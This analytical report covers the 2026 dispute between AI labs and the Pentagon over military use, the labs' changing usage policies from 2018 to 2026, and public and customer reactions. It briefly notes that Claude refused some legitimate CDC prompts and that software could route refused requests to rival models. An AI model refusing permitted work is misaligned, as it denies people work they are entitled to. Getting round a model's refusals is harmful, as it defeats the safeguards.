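The department also controls the main limits on autonomous weapons, which are in its Directive 3000.09. Under Hegseth's memorandum, Michael's office set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The memorandum does not mention the directive, but the board could presumably waive it because it is not a statute.

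*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) agrees that companies should not settle these questions, but would leave them to legislatures, treaties and the public. It argues that a company's own code of conduct for its model cannot replace democratic government, and that a very comprehensive code leaves less room for public debate. It also credits Anthropic with resisting the government more forcefully than any other major AI company had. The paper's position is compatible with Amodei's claim that the two limits were a temporary measure until Congress acted.

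The department's best reply is that it cannot wait for a statute on each new technology, because technologies usually arrive before the laws that govern them. Officials already make such judgements about aircraft and missiles, under the supervision of courts and congressional committees. This arrangement works better for weapons than for surveillance, because people rarely learn that an agency has secretly analysed their records and so have little chance to challenge it in court or complain to Congress.

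### Why OpenAI and Google signed

OpenAI said that the military needs strong AI models because its potential adversaries are adopting them, and that it wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the labs. Altman had planned to do only unclassified work until he found the department "flexible" that week. He also sympathized with officials who had heard the industry warn about China and then say, in his words, "we won't help you, and we think you are kind of evil". OpenAI put the deal's value at a few million dollars, compared with revenue of more than $20 billion. That makes immediate profit an unlikely motive, though an early supplier may be well placed to win larger contracts.

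OpenAI mainly argues that technical safeguards work better than written prohibitions. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said that usage policies on their own "are not a guarantee of anything", and that Anthropic depended on them because it had removed other safeguards from its classified models. The court record largely supports her, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its red lines.

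OpenAI says the technical safeguards around its model include refusal training and software that flags forbidden requests. It also argues that its cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on board. But this restriction is incomplete, since a model in the cloud could still choose targets and send them to a weapon while the connection lasted.

OpenAI's comparison with its rivals also needs checking. The company said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" for national security work. Yet Axios reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to do unclassified work with the Pentagon without the guardrails they apply to ordinary users. Both accounts could be accurate if the safeguards OpenAI lifted were not the key ones, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were.

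OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every lab and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. Equal terms could have produced a shared limit without an agreement among competitors, because the department would have applied the same safeguards to all of them. Michael also wanted all the labs on "the same exact terms", but he wanted this because he needed interchangeable suppliers, and he wanted every lab to accept the principle of all lawful use, according to Defense One (2026). Legal experts told Nolan that Google's April agreement was weaker than OpenAI's.

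Google made its fullest defence in a memo to staff by Kent Walker, its parent company's president of global affairs. According to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*, Walker wrote that working with governments helps democracies benefit from AI. He pointed out that Google's earlier classified work had included cyber security, translation for diplomats and healthcare for veterans. He called AI "not appropriate" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But he also argued that Google was acting in line with other major labs and that governments could already use open-source AI.

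Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has defended military work by arguing that the world has become more dangerous and that democratic values may not survive. He said that Google requires a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objects that Google cannot weigh the harms of uses it will never hear about. In February, Google withdrew from a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. Its reviewers could assess that project because they knew what it was for, but they would not learn from a contract for all lawful purposes what the military will do with the model.

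Hassabis has also argued that working closely with Google's leaders gives him a seat "at the table" when safety issues arise. Turner, who spent months campaigning against the deal inside Google, responds that it contained no binding concessions to the staff who objected, though he acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

### When a less careful rival is a good reason to supply

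Supplying the military can be justified because a less careful company would otherwise do the work, but only if the careful company's involvement leads to a better result and the company is willing to stop if its safeguards fail. Without those conditions, the argument would justify anything that someone else was prepared to do, including helping with mass surveillance because a rival would do it with fewer safeguards. OpenAI rejects this extreme version. Altman promised not to conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he considers it unconstitutional.

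xAI was a less careful rival in this case, since it had already accepted all lawful use at every level of classification. OpenAI's decision to sign did not keep xAI out, because the department wanted several suppliers and signed with both. Anthropic left after insisting on stricter contract terms than OpenAI had.

OpenAI could reply that work done on its model would otherwise be done on a model with weaker safeguards. If its safeguards are better, they do help, particularly against mistakes and careless misuse. They protect less against deliberate misuse, because someone whose request ChatGPT refuses could try Grok, and the software that Wei and Shu propose could make the switch automatically. OpenAI's safeguards would prevent a forbidden use only if the other suppliers had equivalent ones, so its failure to secure equal terms for every lab is a serious problem for its position.

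The argument can also be self-fulfilling, because each lab that signs gives the next one a reason to sign. In February, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had limited bargaining power because its peers were willing to comply. By April, Walker was citing the other labs' approach to defend Google. Turner thinks Google might have built a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier, though he concedes that xAI would still have supplied its models.

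The argument from competition with China has the same structure, with a rival state in place of a rival company. It is persuasive for uses that affect the outcome of the competition, as long as the United States remains more careful than China. The United States could no longer claim to be more careful if it adopted every use that China might adopt.

### What the two positions predict

If the Pentagon is right, having several suppliers will remove the danger of a refusal during an operation. Officials will also follow surveillance law and Directive 3000.09 without pressure from suppliers, and Congress will act where the law proves inadequate. A decision to waive the directive's tests for an AI weapon would count against this position. So would evidence that the military was analysing purchased data on Americans in bulk, especially if Congress learned of it and did nothing.

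If OpenAI is right, its software and engineers will stop at least some forbidden uses, and it will end the contract if the department breaks the terms. Most of this evidence is secret, although OpenAI might be able to publish the number of refused requests without revealing operations. Its position also implies that later contracts will have safeguards at least as strong as its own, and Google's agreement is early evidence against that. If Hassabis is right that taking part gives Google influence, Google should obtain stronger terms when it renews its contract.

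Altman said that OpenAI would "look like geniuses" if its deal calmed the conflict between the department and the industry, and would otherwise seem rushed and careless. Anthropic received its formal designation four days later. The deal may have spared other labs a similar dispute, but it did not settle the existing one.

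## How the labs' military policies changed from 2018 to 2026

Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all published restrictions on military use and later loosened them. Much of the loosening came before the Department of War first demanded that labs allow military use for "all lawful purposes", so the 2026 ultimatum can explain only part of it.

### Google's pledge and its removal

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, under pressure from staff who opposed Project Maven, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. In them, Google listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

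- technology likely to cause overall harm, though Google might accept a material risk if the benefits substantially outweighed it
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
- surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

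The principles still allowed some military work. In the same document, Google said it would continue to help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In December 2022, while the principles were still in force, Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract, according to The Next Web.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the new principles promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the change, keeps two items from the old list in another form. Google will still ask whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, and it will stay consistent with international law and human rights. The post drops the pledges on weapons and surveillance without mentioning them. Outsiders could have checked a particular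 project against the old weapons pledge, but to check one against the new test they would need to know how Google had weighed the benefits and risks.

Google justified the revision by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and arguing that democracies should lead. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. The Pentagon awarded Google its contract for AI prototypes five months after the revision.

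The 2025 post also said Google would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on general-purpose technology. The 2018 principles included a similar consideration. This distinction helps explain two decisions in 2026 that otherwise seem contradictory.

On 11 February 2026, Google told the government that it was leaving a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for software that turns a commander's spoken orders, such as "left", into instructions for a swarm of autonomous drones. Google had advanced in the contest but withdrew after an internal ethics review. In late April it signed the classified agreement that gave the Pentagon access to its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". Bloomberg revealed the withdrawal on the day that Google confirmed the agreement, about eleven weeks after Google had withdrawn. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s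 classified AI deal* incorrectly describes the two decisions as having happened on the same day.

The drone software would have been a custom part of a weapon system, whereas Gemini is a general product that the military can apply as it likes. The Next Web reasonably doubts that this distinction has much effect on a classified network, where the Pentagon could use Gemini for similar purposes. But Google's reviewers still stopped a project after the company had dropped its weapons pledge, while a competitor stayed in the contest. Axios described xAI as the only frontier lab bidding, although OpenAI had a limited role translating voice commands, without controlling drones or selecting targets.

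### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others and kept a ban on developing or using weapons, but it no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes that day's revision only as an effort to be clearer and give more specific guidance.

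OpenAI said it wanted simple rules for a public that now used its tools every day. It also told Army Technology that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it "was not clear" whether the old policy allowed this. OpenAI had therefore begun work for a military agency before it removed the ban. It deleted the whole ban, although an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have resolved the doubt.

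Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons, narrowly defined. By late 2026 the military was using ChatGPT on Maven, consistent with her prediction. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, thought the new wording put flexibility and legal compliance ahead of safety.

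OpenAI's public policy, in the version that took effect on 20 November 2026, still forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons. But OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that existing agreements continue to apply. The ban therefore binds ordinary customers, and the Pentagon's contract sets its own terms.

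OpenAI also loosened one of its red lines in 2026. In February the red line was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", although the contract was less strict. On 8 July OpenAI published principles for national security work, in which it refuses to support weapons that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". It says that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but that people must make informed decisions beforehand about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints.

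A weapon could meet those conditions and still choose and attack each target by itself, which would make it fully autonomous under the definition that the Pentagon and Anthropic use. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls the February restrictions "consistent with the principles", but the July wording allows some of what the February wording excluded.

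The new principles are less clearly a retreat on surveillance. They protect everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including foreigners living in the United States. They also prohibit using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights. However, OpenAI defines the forbidden collection and analysis as "unauthorized or unconstrained", so a programme that officials had authorised and limited in some way might be allowed.

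OpenAI tightened at least one rule. Its *Usage Policies* (2025) prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in national security and other areas without human review. The November 2026 version extends the rule to all high-stakes actions.

### Meta's exception for the United States

Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, but its acceptable use policy prohibited uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage. In early November 2024, Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors, according to NDTV.

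*Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) announced Meta's policy change without mentioning the ban. Meta's partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. Some of the work was routine, such as helping technicians search aircraft maintenance documents, but Scale AI, another contractor, was already adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

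Clegg argued that China and other competitors were racing to develop open models, and that the world would be safer if American models became the standard. He left ethical limits to governments, which he said were responsible for using AI in line with international law.

Meta's ban on military use of Llama had not worked well. TechRadar noted that researchers had found evidence that China had already used Llama for defence. Meta has no practical way to take a model back once someone has downloaded it, so the ban mainly restrained organisations that cared about complying with its licence, probably including American defence contractors.

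### Anthropic's exceptions and the two limits it kept

Anthropic began making exceptions before it partnered with Palantir. In mid-2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. It said it was adapting its terms to the agencies' missions and legal powers. All its other restrictions remained, including those on malicious cyber operations and "the design or use of weapons".

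On 7 November 2024, three days after Meta's announcement, Anthropic said it was joining Palantir and Amazon Web Services to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) reports that the partners expected Claude to find patterns in large amounts of data and help officials prepare for operations in urgent situations.

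Anthropic's public account of the exceptions then omitted some of what its private terms allowed. In December 2025, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* still gave foreign intelligence analysis as its only example and stated that the other restrictions remained. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The two texts would be compatible if Anthropic does not regard a lawful military operation as "malicious". Even then, someone who read only the public page would not have known that the company had approved offensive cyber work.

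Some of the loosening had a practical reason, which was that rules written for the general public can easily obstruct an agency doing legitimate work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

Direct pressure explains later concessions. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic then agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions. Between mid-2024 and February 2026, its position on weapons narrowed from a general ban on designing or using them to a refusal to power fully autonomous ones.

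Anthropic kept that refusal and its limit on mass domestic surveillance. The court found that the policy for Pentagon work had contained both "at all times". Anthropic argued that removing them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", a claim it had not made about any of the restrictions it gave up.

### The changes in order

xAI had no known military pledge to abandon. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), a defence official confirmed on 23 February that the company had accepted "all lawful use". The agreement gave the department a possible replacement for Claude four days before Anthropic's deadline.

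| Date | Company | Earlier position | New position | Stated reason | Contract or rival move nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | No published list of forbidden uses | No weapons; no surveillance that violates international norms | Powerful technology raises questions about its use | Staff protest over Project Maven |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | No "military and warfare" | No harm to others, including by developing or using weapons | Clarity; some national security work fits its mission | Existing work with DARPA |
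| Mid-2024 | Anthropic | General usage policy | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed for selected agencies | Agencies' missions and legal powers | Claude offered to intelligence agencies through Amazon; Palantir partnership in November |
| November 2024 | Meta | No "military, warfare" or espionage | Exception for US agencies and contractors | American leadership over China in open models | Lockheed Martin, Palantir and others as partners |
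| February 2025 | Google | The 2018 list | Human oversight, a weighing of benefits and risks, international law | Global competition; democracies should lead | Change of administration; Pentagon contract in July |
| Autumn 2025 to February 2026 | Anthropic | Military policy with more than two restrictions | Most restrictions dropped in talks; two kept | Respect for the military's expertise; two uses unsafe or undemocratic | Demand for "all lawful uses" |
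| February 2026 | xAI | No known military pledge | "All lawful use" on classified systems | None reported | Threat to remove Claude |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | No agreement for classified work | "All lawful purposes", with three red lines | The military needs strong models; calming the dispute | Exclusion of Anthropic the same day |
| April 2026 | Google | No agreement to supply Gemini for classified work | "Any lawful government purpose"; "should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Helping democracies benefit from AI; in line with other labs | Agreements with xAI and OpenAI |
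| July 2026 | OpenAI | No use to direct autonomous weapons | No autonomous attacks without "appropriate" human authorisation and limits set by people | Changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and threats | Expanding work with the US and allied governments |

### Pressure, rivalry or changed convictions

Critics and companies explain these changes differently. The government may have forced the labs to change their policies, the labs may have copied each other, or their leaders may have changed their minds about war and China. Each explanation implies different timing for the changes.

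If government pressure was the cause, policies should change soon after a demand or threat, and 2026 fits that pattern well. In a January memorandum quoted by Notebookcheck, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". xAI, OpenAI and Google all signed within four months. A source admitted to Axios that the quarrel with Anthropic also helped the Pentagon show the other labs what kind of talks to expect.

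Pressure does not explain the earlier changes well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all loosened their policies in 2024, under the previous administration, and there is no public sign that anyone had threatened them. The Pentagon did want AI. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then its deputy secretary, called AI a key part of its approach to innovation, though she said most products on offer were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. But the prospect of a contract is an inducement, and a company that declines it loses only the business. Google's revision of February 2025 is harder to classify. It came two weeks after the inauguration, which suggests that Google wanted to please the new administration, but no known demand preceded it.

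If rivalry caused the changes, other labs should have followed soon after one moved. Anthropic's announcement came only three days after Meta's, but the timing was probably a coincidence, because Anthropic had published its exceptions months earlier and three companies could hardly have negotiated a partnership in three days. The other changes of 2024 were months apart, and Google's came more than a year after OpenAI's. The labs may have been pursuing the same customer without responding to each other.

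Rivalry between the labs is easier to see in 2026. OpenAI signed on the day Anthropic lost its place, and Google later defended its agreement partly by pointing to the other labs. But these events fit government pressure equally well, because the department used competition to apply that pressure. A threat to replace a supplier is credible only if a rival is willing to take the work, and xAI had just shown that it was. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether rivalry or government pressure mattered more in those weeks.

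If convictions about war and China were the cause, policies should change after events that alter people's views, even when no contract is available. The most obvious event of this kind was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but none of these companies loosened its published policy for almost two years after it. When they did, it was usually around the time of government work. Evidence that China was using Llama for defence appeared shortly before Meta's exception, which gives Clegg's argument some support. Rivalry with China does not explain why Google also dropped its pledge on surveillance, since that pledge had only ruled out surveillance that violated international norms.

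A lab's stated convictions are more credible when it gives up revenue to act on them. Amodei said that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is Anthropic's own, but the decision is consistent with a sincere fear of autocracy, which would also explain why the company supplied American intelligence agencies early and refused to help with domestic mass surveillance. Its refusal in February 2026 put far more revenue at risk. Google's exit from the drone contest is weaker evidence of conviction, because the prize was small for a company of its size.

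Most plausibly, the prospect of government work led the labs to loosen their policies in 2024 and early 2025, and pressure that was credible because rivals were willing to take the work pushed them further in 2026. Convictions explain the limits Anthropic kept better than they explain the timing of any company's changes.

This account rests on five companies and about ten changes, too few to rule out other explanations. The changes are also not independent, since nearly all of them involved the same customer. The war in Ukraine, competition with China, the Pentagon's interest and the usefulness of the models all grew over the same few years, so each explanation predicts more military work after 2023. The models' growing usefulness alone might account for much of the pattern. OpenAI gave up little by banning military use when its models could do little for a military, and the ban lasted until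 they could do more.

The dates are also less exact than they look. Companies changed their public policies some time after deciding to, and sometimes after the work had begun. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon changed without an announcement and became public only through a lawsuit. Google and xAI may have made similar decisions that outsiders haven't seen. A better test would need a lab that faced the same threats when no rival could replace it, or the same rivals without any threats, but no such lab exists.

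### Which limits lasted

By the end of 2026, none of the labs' broad bans on military use still applied to the US military. Google and OpenAI deleted theirs, while Meta kept its ban but exempted the US government. OpenAI's public policy still bans use for weapons, but the company can waive that ban for partners it approves. The broad bans were vulnerable because they prohibited harmless work as well as dangerous work. OpenAI could point to secure software and Meta to aircraft maintenance, but each company lifted far more restrictions than it needed to allow that work.

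Narrow bans held up better, though not reliably. Anthropic's two limits were the only ones in these five companies' policies that survived a threat to the company's business. They interfered little with the Pentagon's current operations, since Amodei knew of no case in which either had obstructed the military, and Anthropic had publicly tied them to its reason for existing. OpenAI declared the same two limits but within five months rewrote the one on autonomous weapons to allow some of these weapons. Google's refusal to build drone software was narrower still, because it applied to one project and Google has not published a rule that would require it to refuse similar projects.

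The labs' promises to obey the law lasted better than their other commitments. The clearest example is Google, which kept its commitment to international law and human rights when it removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance. No company has withdrawn such a promise, and no customer has asked one to. These promises are easy to keep because they don't prohibit anything the Pentagon says it wants to do.

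The standard of "appropriate" human control has become almost as common. Google's April agreement refers to "appropriate human oversight and control", and OpenAI's July principles to "appropriate levels of human authorization". Both resemble the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09. The two competing labs reached similar limits on autonomous weapons without any agreement between them, by adopting language close to what their customer already used.

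## How customers reacted

The Pentagon rewarded the labs that accepted its terms. Other customers could have encouraged labs to refuse, by leaving one that accepted or moving to one that didn't. At the end of February 2026 they had an unusually clear choice between two similar products, ChatGPT and Claude, and for a few days many Americans acted on it. It is hard to establish how many, because most published figures are percentage changes from an unknown starting point.

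### The first four days

The most detailed figures come from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, the day after OpenAI reached its agreement. The average daily change over the previous 30 days had been 9%.

A 295% rise means that uninstalls almost quadrupled, but it does not show what share of users left. If one user in 1,000 normally deleted the app each day, about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. Between 28 February and 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their earlier level (a 200% rise), so those four days produced as many uninstalls as twelve ordinary days. Some people who deleted the app may have kept using ChatGPT in a browser, and deleting the app does not cancel a subscription.

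Other measures of ChatGPT's popularity moved much less. Its American downloads fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but they had risen 14% on Friday, so Sunday's downloads were only about 6% below Thursday's. The app's daily American users fell by 13% and then 5%, but on Sunday the number was only 2% lower than on 23 February. Visits to the website on Sunday were 17% lower than on 23 February, but that was a Monday, and comparing a Sunday with a working day probably exaggerates the fall. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose 3% on Monday 2 March.

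Claude gained proportionally more. Its U.S. downloads roughly doubled in two days, rising 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. It reached the top of Apple's U.S. chart on Saturday, and on Monday it had more U.S. downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. In-app subscription revenue rose by about 60% over Friday and Saturday, which suggests that some of the new users paid.

But Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT to begin with. Its daily users in the United States grew by about 27% over three days, while ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger than Claude's. If that ratio held in the United States and every additional Claude user had left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.5% of its users there.

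Some of Claude's rise had other causes. It went from 124th in Apple's American chart on 28 January to the twenties by 22 February, two days before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. The dispute clearly helped, because the last twenty or so places are the hardest to climb. But Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* notes that several product launches had made Claude popular with businesses. Anthropic had also recently released a feature that lets new users import another chatbot's memory of them, which made switching easier.

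Google's Gemini also benefited slightly, with American downloads rising 9% as the dispute peaked, compared with a usual 2%. Yet Gemini was already available to military staff on GenAI.mil, so anyone who left ChatGPT for Gemini had moved from one Pentagon supplier to another. People seem to have reacted more to OpenAI's very visible deal than to military work in general.

The most dramatic percentage increases started from small numbers. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose 775% on Saturday, doubled on Sunday and rose another 480% on Monday, to just over 5,000. These figures imply about 430 reviews on Saturday and about 50 on Friday. A few thousand angry people can produce increases like these, even for an app with hundreds of millions of users.

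After customers protested against OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company should not have rushed and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. OpenAI amended the contract soon afterwards, so the protest had some effect even though few users left.

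### The QuitGPT campaign

QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, began before the Pentagon deal. In mid-February Futurism reported that the campaign had more than 700,000 supporters and that its founders were critics of the Trump administration and its immigration enforcement. After the deal, people urging others to leave ChatGPT also mentioned a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group that supports Trump. Even an accurate count of boycotters would therefore not measure opposition to military AI alone.

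In early March the boycott campaign claimed 2.5 million participants. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that this included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or only shared news of the boycott. By June the campaign's total was four million, based on "website signatures, share counts on social media, and credible app usage data", according to its website, quoted in Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. Adding these together could count the same person several times and would include people who had never used ChatGPT.

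Some figures also changed meaning as journalists repeated them. Futurism reported 700,000 supporters, who could take part just by spreading the word. Two months later, The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) described 700,000 people who had pledged to cancel their subscriptions. The organisers say in an interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, that uninstalls rose by "almost 600%" after the deal, about twice Sensor Tower's estimate.

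The organisers' largest total, 4.5 million, is about 0.5% of ChatGPT's audience, which FOX 4 put at more than 900 million people a week. The most important claim for revenue is that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions, which MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* attributes to the campaign's website. If each had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $360 million a year, less than 2% of its revenue at the time of more than $20 billion. The true figure is probably much lower, since nobody outside OpenAI can check the cancellations and some customers will have returned.

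MediaPost argues that consumer boycotts seldom work even when people understand the product and have an alternative, and that most AI users have neither. The claim about alternatives seems wrong for chatbots, since Claude was the most downloaded app in the country that week. But Claude was an alternative only because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. If every lab had signed, unhappy customers would have had no frontier model to switch to.

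The campaign's growth also slowed. By its own count, it gained about 1.5 million participants between early March and 22 April, but its total was still four million in June.

### What Americans told pollsters

Many more people object to military uses of AI than left ChatGPT. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (ITIF, 2026) describes a survey that ITIF, a technology think tank, commissioned two days before the deadline. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in March for The Economist. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (Demand Progress, 2026) describes a third poll, which Data for Progress ran for the campaign group Demand Progress. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the strongest method, a telephone survey of a random sample, but it covers military uses and not the rights of companies.

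| Poll | Date and sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February; 1,976 adults, online | Companies may restrict use, for example by banning domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or must give the military full access | 53% for restrictions, 29% for full access |
| YouGov | 6–9 March; US adults | Companies may restrict military use, or the military may use AI tools any way it wants | 44% for restrictions, 25% for the military |
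| Demand Progress | Published 11 March; voters | Whether the government should be able to compel "unrestricted access" for military operations | 53% said it should not |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March; 1,397 adults, by telephone; margin of 3.3 points | The military using AI to select targets | 51% opposed, 36% in favour |
| Quinnipiac University | Same | The military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes" | 45% in favour, 44% opposed |

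Two other polls had similar results. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that had criticised the designation of Anthropic, announced that three quarters of Americans supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

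Wording accounts for some of the differences. Respondents split evenly on surveillance when the interviewer mentioned security, but a majority backed the companies when ITIF's question mentioned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Politics may account for more. In ITIF's survey, 43% of Republicans favoured letting companies set restrictions (ITIF, 2026). In YouGov's survey less than two weeks later, 24% did, compared with 64% of Democrats. The lower Republican figure may reflect wording, since YouGov's question did not name the forbidden uses, but Trump had also publicly attacked Anthropic by then.

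Quinnipiac also found a wide age gap. Gen Z, which it defines as people born from 1997 to 2008, opposed AI target selection by 69% to 24%, while the oldest group narrowly supported it. A company whose customers are mostly young therefore has more to lose. The public's objection is also broader than Anthropic's, since Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude to propose targets. This unease predates the dispute. In a survey Gallup conducted in 2025, 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries.

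Opinions like these are a poor guide to what people will buy, because people evidently keep using products they have doubts about. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time.

### What Anthropic feared and what it earned

Anthropic depends more on businesses than on consumers. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, reported in June that more than 1,000 customers were each spending over $1 million a year with the company. Government contracts supplied less than 1% of its revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The main commercial risk of defying the Pentagon was therefore losing business customers that held military contracts or wanted to avoid trouble with the administration.

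Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that businesses would "put pencils down" on projects with Anthropic and called the situation a nightmare for the company. Anthropic cited a near-term loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in its complaint, and its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court in California that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions".

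In public, however, Amodei assured customers that the designation left most of them unaffected. The two statements are compatible, because he was describing the designation's legal scope, while Rao was estimating how customers might behave if some of them read it as broadly as possible. Hegseth's original announcement gave them reason to read it that way. Both statements also suited their audiences, since the company needed to show a judge serious harm and to reassure its customers.

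Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the designation, despite fears of a collapse. It rose from the previous quarter by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026, the first full one after the designation, and by about 47% in the third. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue for the first nine months totaled $33.2 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

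These figures refute Ives's forecast, if he meant that businesses would generally stop buying, but not Rao's. Anthropic might have earned $36 billion in those nine months without the designation, and a loss of almost $3 billion would not be noticeable in the total. The near-term loss that Anthropic told the court it feared is even harder to detect, because ordinary competition reduced revenue by roughly as much. Price cuts and discounts lowered it by about $600 million between the second and third quarters alone.

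The company still listed the dispute as a risk when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), says that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the ban and the designation. It also warns that customers could delay or decide against purchases, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies routinely include such warnings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But a company that had already measured a large loss would be expected to report it to investors as a fact rather than a possibility, so Anthropic had probably not identified one by October.

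### Why revenue cannot show who was right

Anthropic's growth began before its stand, so it does not show that customers rewarded the company for it. BingX's *Anthropic annual revenue races past $19 billion* (2026) reports that by 5 March the company's revenue, projected over a full year, had passed $19 billion, up from $9 billion late in 2025. The article attributes the increase to wider use of Anthropic's models and of Claude Code, its programming tool. The designation had been made only the day before, too recently to explain a doubling over several months.

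Existing customers were also spending more. PitchBook conservatively estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 one year spent $140 the next, even after accounting for those who left. The increase could reflect loyalty to a company with principles, but businesses that found its programming tool useful would also spend more.

In June, in another dispute with the government, the Department of Commerce restricted exports of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers until the restrictions ended. Revenue in those months therefore reflects the designation, the export restrictions, new products, price cuts and any goodwill from February, and these effects can't be separated.

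The same caution applies to OpenAI, whose growth reportedly slowed in the autumn. Customers who objected to its deal would probably have left in March, when it was in the news, rather than six months later. Competitors' products and falling prices are more likely causes. Anthropic's growth also slowed sharply in the third quarter, although it had refused the Pentagon's terms, so a slowdown is not a sign that customers were punishing a lab.

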